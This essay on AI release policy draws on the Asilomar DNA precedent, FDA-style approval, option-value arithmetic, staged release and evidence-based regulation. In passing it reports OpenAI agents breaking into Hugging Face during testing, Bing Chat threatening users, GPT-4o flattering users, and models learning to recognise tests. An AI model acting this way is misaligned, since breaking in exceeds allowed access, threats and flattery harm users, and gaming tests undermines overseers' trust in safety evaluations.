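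In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The biologists asked only for caution about a wider group of experiments with animal DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes their statement that these should "not be undertaken lightly".

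The pause was meant to last until scientists could meet to assess the risks. Many of the people doing these experiments were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. The scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that research should resume, and that every experiment should include containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

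Scientists used ordinary laboratory care for the safest experiments and sealed cabinets or special buildings for riskier ones. They also used weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Participants still ruled out a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines allowed no more than one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria to survive outside laboratory conditions. Scientists could check this limit by counting the survivors, even though nobody knew how dangerous a new combination of genes was.

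Meanwhile, researchers tested the fears. In one set of NIH experiments, they gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s. In 2008 Berg wrote that countless experiments had taken place "without reported incident". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this remark in support of similar controls on AI.

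The clean record does not show that the precautions prevented a disaster. It continued after the NIH relaxed the rules, which suggests that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. The pause still looks reasonable, because nobody knew this in 1974 and the delay to the riskiest work was short.

Critics mainly object to what Asilomar left out. The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, one open question at the time was whether it was ethical to move genes between species. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the public was already debating human genetic engineering before the meeting. Researchers also judged the risks of their own work, and the people it might harm had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted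 some research at Harvard and MIT, and a panel of residents then examined the risks.

### Whether AI could have something like drug approval

Geoffrey Hinton wants an FDA-style approval process for AI, Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton argues that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement.

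In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett also talked about releasing models once they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)), but the June executive order made vetting voluntary.

Testing can stand in for understanding if people use the same thing that researchers tested, if researchers can measure the outcomes that matter, and if someone can intervene when things go wrong. A regulator also has to know who is developing what. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

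A tablet contains the same molecule in the pharmacy as in the trial, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model can change through further training or new scaffolding, and Carpenter and Ezell note that this makes it hard to tell when a model is new enough to need fresh approval. A regulator could require a company to sell only the tested version, but drug trials take years and customers now move to new AI models within weeks.

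The problem is smaller for a product with one purpose. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approving frontier models before release, notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. The AI Now Institute likewise thinks FDA-style rules suit specific applications best. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for general-purpose models, which have too many uses for officials to foresee every harm.

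Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone give their probabilities. They compare AI testing with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A benchmark score, like a count of extra heartbeats, is quick and cheap to obtain but may not track what people care about. The obvious remedy is to measure real outcomes, as the heart trial did, but this works only for harms that are fairly common. A rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

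*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average rate of harm in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the death rates in the heart trial, *n* is about 380. To detect a rise from one death in 100,000 to two, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group.

A company with a billion users could run a trial that large, for example to test whether a chatbot's flattery worsens its users' mental health. But no trial of any size would work for the worst harms people fear from AI. A trial can reveal that a drug is dangerous because the drug harms only the people who take it, whereas an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help would kill people in both the treatment and control groups.

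An anaesthetist can turn off the gas, and the FDA can take a drug off the market, though neither can undo harm already done. A company can likewise shut off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters. It is then more like the bacteria that worried Berg, because it can be copied anywhere.

Approval before release may also come too late. Carpenter and Ezell observe that while a failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, someone might steal an unreleased AI model and use it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. For dangers during development, the recombinant DNA guidelines are a better precedent than drug approval because they applied to the research itself. OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed a similar pattern, ending after the company improved its containment.

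Berg's letter could reach most of the laboratories capable of the experiments, and many depended on government grants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats Asilomar as evidence that scientists will agree to prohibit research when they are unsure they can contain a threat. But the biologists gave up some months of experiments, whereas an AI company that stops could lose billions of dollars to a rival.

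Carpenter and Ezell think approval could be more workable for frontier models because few companies can train them, though cheaper training might bring in many smaller developers. Far more companies already adapt models than create them. Medicine also has doctors and insurers who can refuse to prescribe or pay for a bad drug, and AI has few equivalents.

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. The AI Now Institute sees this control over sales as the main source of the FDA's power. It considers fines a weaker deterrent because large technology companies can treat them as a business expense. American AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release.

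Opponents of approval worry about delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back one model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that approval would favour large companies. The AI Now Institute, which is much friendlier to regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a more basic objection. The government's actions delayed or interrupted the release of several models in summer 2026, but "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". The objection is hard to answer at present. The 1962 law could require proof because scientists already knew how to run a controlled trial. A regulator that required AI companies to prove safety now would probably have to accept benchmark scores, and might approve a dangerous model much as the FDA approved the heart drugs.

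*Certified Safe* recommends several steps to prepare for approval before a government applies it to frontier models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something closer to Asilomar. Government agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on laboratory biosafety levels, and would set the safeguards for each level. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards were strong enough for the hazard, which is easier than proving that a model is harmless.

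Officials would still have to estimate the hazard. Biologists had an advantage here because they already knew which organisms caused disease, and the bacteria they used stayed much the same while evidence about them accumulated. The NIH could therefore start with strict rules and relax them later. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so evidence that one model is harmless is a weaker reason to relax the rules for the next.

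## When waiting for better evidence is worth its cost

Surgeons in 1846 had little to gain by waiting to use ether, because they could see it work on each patient. The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974, by contrast, expected to learn a lot within months. Economists have worked out fairly exactly when a delay like this is worthwhile. They can tell a developer which facts matter when choosing between releasing an AI model, testing it further and withholding it, but not how dangerous the model is.

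### Why irreversible choices favour waiting

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before making a choice. Information that could not change the choice has no value in this sense.

Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied this idea to a planned ring road around Paris. The government could postpone the road and still build it later, but it could not recover the old public forest that the road would destroy. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, likewise found a case for restricting activities that might irreversibly damage the environment.

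To put invented numbers on it, say the road is worth 130, and the forest is worth either 200 or 40, with equal chances. The forest is worth 120 on average, so a planner who must decide today builds the road and gets 130. A planner who can first learn the forest's value will keep it if it is worth 200 and build if it is worth 40, which gives 165 on average. The difference of 35 is the option value of leaving the forest alone for now:

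option value = average result of choosing after learning − result of the best choice made today

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that this value exists only if the planner will learn something by waiting and can postpone the decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide for governments, adds that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. So anyone who argues for waiting because we do not understand AI also has to say what people would find out in the meantime and how it could change the decision.

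Option value can also be fairly small. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified protecting more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Sometimes both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it could not recover, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent.

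### A release with a 10% chance of being unsafe

Suppose that a new AI model is worth 100 to society if it is safe and costs society 600 if it is unsafe, and that the chance of its being unsafe is 10%. Releasing it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

The developer could instead wait for a test. Waiting costs 15, and the test catches a share *d* of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. If the developer releases the model only when it passes, waiting is worth

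0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 600 − 15 = 15 + 60*d*

This is more than 30 only if *d* is above 0.25, so the developer should wait for a test that catches half of unsafe models, but not for one that catches a fifth.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, splits the value of waiting into two parts. Here, the first is the 15 the developer would get by releasing the model later without having learned anything, and the second is 60*d*, the value of what the developer learns from the test. The developer should release now only if the 30 from doing so is more than the sum of the two.

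A larger possible loss changes the answer:

| Choice | Loss of 600 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 | −10 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Test catches 10%; release if the model passes | 21 | −15 |
| Test catches 25%; release if the model passes | 30 | 0 |
| Test catches 50%; release if the model passes | 45 | 25 |
| Test catches 90%; release if the model passes | 69 | 65 |

With a loss of 1,000, releasing the model untested does harm on average, so the developer should withhold it unless a good enough test is available. A poor test is still not worth waiting for, but the alternative is now to withhold the model. People who argue that AI tests are too weak to justify a delay often assume that the model is safe enough to release without them, but the weakness of the tests is no evidence of that.

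Passing a weak test or a weak inspection of its internals is little evidence that a model is safe. If releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 1,000 and the test catches less than a tenth of unsafe models, the developer should not release the model even after it passes.

False alarms make a test less valuable. If the loss is 600 and the test wrongly fails a share *f* of safe models, waiting is worth 15 + 60*d* − 90*f*. With *f* at 20%, the test would have to catch more than 55% of unsafe models to justify waiting. With *f* at 50%, even a test that caught every unsafe model would only break even.

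The least reliable number in the example is the 10%. Nobody knows how likely a new frontier model is to cause a disaster, and with a loss of 600 the best choice depends heavily on the guess:

| Chance that the model is unsafe | Value of releasing now | Share of unsafe models the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | more than 50% |
| 10% | 30 | more than 25% |
| 20% | −40 | more than 46% |

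The required share falls and then rises, because at 20% releasing the model is not worth the risk unless the test makes it so. Two people who agree about everything except this probability can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to release the model, test it or shelve it.

They may also count different losses. If the company would bear only a tenth of the 600, releasing now is worth 84 to it and waiting for a perfect test is worth 75, so it would release the model at once, even though society would gain from the test. This is the main reason not to leave the decision to developers, and it applies even if their estimates are honest and accurate.

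Research into better tests can be worthwhile even if no one delays a release. With a loss of 600, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 6 to the value of each tested release, and every developer could use the improved test. No single company would get all of that benefit, so governments have a good reason to pay for some of the work. But the benefit lasts only until models saturate the test or learn to recognise it.

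### What the precautionary principle requires

The best-known rule for acting under scientific uncertainty is the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It states that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

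The Rio version rules out lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing, but only when the threat is serious and the measure is cost-effective. In the release example, a developer could not skip a test that catches half of unsafe models just because nobody has proved the model dangerous. The principle would not require the developer to wait for a test that catches only a fifth, because that test would not be cost-effective.

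Some versions of the precautionary principle go further than the Rio Declaration's and forbid any activity until its supporters prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule forbids everything, because regulation and inaction carry risks too. A government that blocked a model because it might help terrorists would also block any medical benefits the model could bring, and could not prove that blocking it was safe either. Sunstein does not make this objection to mild versions like Rio's. His objection shows that someone has to compare the risks on the two sides, not that those risks are equal.

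Even the mild version of the precautionary principle can conflict with the advice to learn more before acting. Gollier (2001) argues in *Precautionary principle* that the principle contradicts an important intuition about how to deal with risk. If people expect to know much more next year, they may do better to choose their safeguards then. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, connect the principle with option value and ask when it is economically efficient.

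In the model in *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, precaution is justified more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty. A pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the same gamble, so the value of caution depends on research, though people often present the two as rivals. The model also favours precaution more often when the same person decides both now and later. In AI, if one company waits, a rival may make the later decision instead.

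### Learning from use

So far the example has assumed that the developer cannot undo the harm. Suppose instead that the developer would quickly notice an unsafe model and withdraw it, at a total loss of 50 rather than 600. Releasing now is then worth 85, and waiting for a perfect test only 75. For ordinary faults, such as a chatbot's clumsy answers, this is a good argument for releasing first and correcting later.

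OpenAI argued in 2023 that it could not predict in a laboratory all the ways people would use or abuse its models, so it had to learn from real use, and that releasing gradually stronger systems would give society time to adapt. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its claim about the limits of laboratory testing has some support. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are usually critical of AI companies, describe a tool for predicting sepsis. It did well in its maker's own validation but badly in hospitals, where it missed about two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

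A staged release tries to get this knowledge more cheaply. In the example with a loss of 600, imagine that the developer gives the model to a tenth of its users first. Delaying everyone else costs 13.5. If the model is unsafe, the trial causes a loss of 60, and there is a chance *u* that the developer notices in time to cancel the wider release. The plan is worth

90 − 13.5 − 0.1 × (60*u* + 600 × (1 − *u*)) = 16.5 + 54*u*

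With *u* at 80% that comes to about 60, twice the value of releasing to everyone at once.

The formula assumes that a tenth of the users do a tenth of the damage. That seems about right for flattery or bad medical advice, but it is wrong for an attack that a single user could carry out. If that user is among the first tenth, the trial prevents nothing, and the plan is worth only 16.5. The developer would do better to choose the first users carefully, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, than at random, though carefully chosen users are less likely to reveal how criminals would use the model.

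Economists disagree about how far the argument for waiting, which holds for all-or-nothing choices, also applies to choices of amount, such as how many users get a model. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard results change when a landowner can develop part of the land. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the prospect of learning still favours keeping options open in most such cases, and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

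Learning from use also takes time, and a technology becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't foresee a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they know the harms, changing it has become slow and expensive.

OpenAI easily withdrew one version of GPT-4o but struggled to retire the model itself. It withdrew a flattering version within days of users noticing the flattery. But when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, only 15 months after GPT-4o's release, so many users objected that it quickly brought the old model back for paying customers.

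Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct later. A model that runs on its developer's computers is much easier to correct than one that anyone can download. This is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before publishing a model's parameters than before selling access to it.

### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Laws can be hard to reverse too. In September 2024, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" on AI should rest on strong evidence of the risks. They worried that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. Days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and also called for an evidence-based approach.

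Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to act. They recommended research on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted developers to disclose more, and an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real misuse.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence can prevent people from getting it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. They think the opposite about process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

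They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having third parties assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 at least in part, while Britain had adopted only one, its testing institute.

Companies have good reasons not to volunteer this information. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, since an email from a worried engineer may later help someone sue. A legal duty to keep records would reduce the advantage companies gain by not looking for dangers.

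Casper and colleagues also warn against treating a clean record as proof of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

The argument over motives is less useful. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's, and complain that the 17 researchers' article did not disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. Transformer observed that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy had opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. The researchers should have disclosed their ties. But AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* concedes that the comparison with tobacco has limits, because some leading figures in AI draw attention to its risks themselves.

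The two groups agree on policy more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the International AI Safety Report, which describes the evidence dilemma. By July 2025, all 17 researchers and three others were recommending tests before release, more public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers, much of which is on Casper's list. The two groups still disagree about how much the law should require before better evidence is available.

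Process rules can help even if they don't settle much by themselves. A company can only report what its tests show, but disclosure lets other people find out how weak those tests are. METR, for instance, could criticise Anthropic's staff survey only because the company had shared the questions. In the release example, finding out how weak a test is means learning the value of *d*.

### Reducing the damage instead

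Better tests help people avoid releasing an unsafe model. Resilience means preparing society so that an unsafe model does less damage, for instance by fixing vulnerable software or having suppliers check who orders dangerous biological materials.

In the release example, halving the loss from 600 to 300 raises the value of releasing now from 30 to 60, and a test must then catch more than half of unsafe models to be worth the delay. If the loss were 150, even a perfect test would not be worth the delay. These defences also work no matter which model causes the trouble, so nobody has to identify it in advance.

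Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence today and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models or restricting access to them will be enough. They also think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but patients will not benefit until clinical trials also get faster.

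Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI executives and the campaigners who oppose them for assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they reject preserving the status quo for its own sake. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

One difficulty with their argument is that if organisations adapt slowly, they will also be slow to build defences, while a criminal can use a new hacking tool without waiting for institutions to change. Anthropic's Project Glasswing ran into this problem when Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities much faster than overloaded volunteers could fix them. Resilience may therefore depend on the extra time that staged releases provide.

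In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work on "societal resilience".

### Deciding in advance what evidence will count

A developer or government can also commit to a response before the evidence arrives. Under an if-then commitment, a specified test result triggers a specified response, such as tighter security or a halt to the release. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks contain if-then commitments. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar blueprint for governments, which would match possible developments in AI to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks much easier could still agree on what to do if it does.

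Such a commitment depends on how reliably its trigger detects danger. If a test catches a quarter of dangerous models, the other three quarters will not set off the response. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests a partial remedy, which is to respond once a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic in effect did this when it wrote the extra risk report without concluding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

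This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, as drug law does. The rule then needs a standard of proof, and the release example shows how to set one. If a safe model brings a benefit of 100 and an unsafe one does harm of 600, release is worthwhile as long as the chance that the model is unsafe is below one in seven. If the harm is 100,000, the chance must be below about one in 1,000. To lower the estimate that far from a starting point of 10%, a developer would need a test that catches more than 99% of unsafe models.

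Nobody can yet show that a test of a frontier model catches 99% of dangers. A strict burden of proof for the worst harms would therefore amount to a ban for now, much like the pause some campaigners want. For smaller and more reversible harms, developers could often meet the standard today. A regulator could reasonably set the standard by use, demanding stronger evidence before a model controls a power grid than before it helps with homework.

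Some safeguards don't have to wait for better science. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which experts lack a consensus from those where experts agree on what to do but companies have failed to do it. A delay for research can help only with the first kind, because with the second, companies already have the information they would be waiting for.
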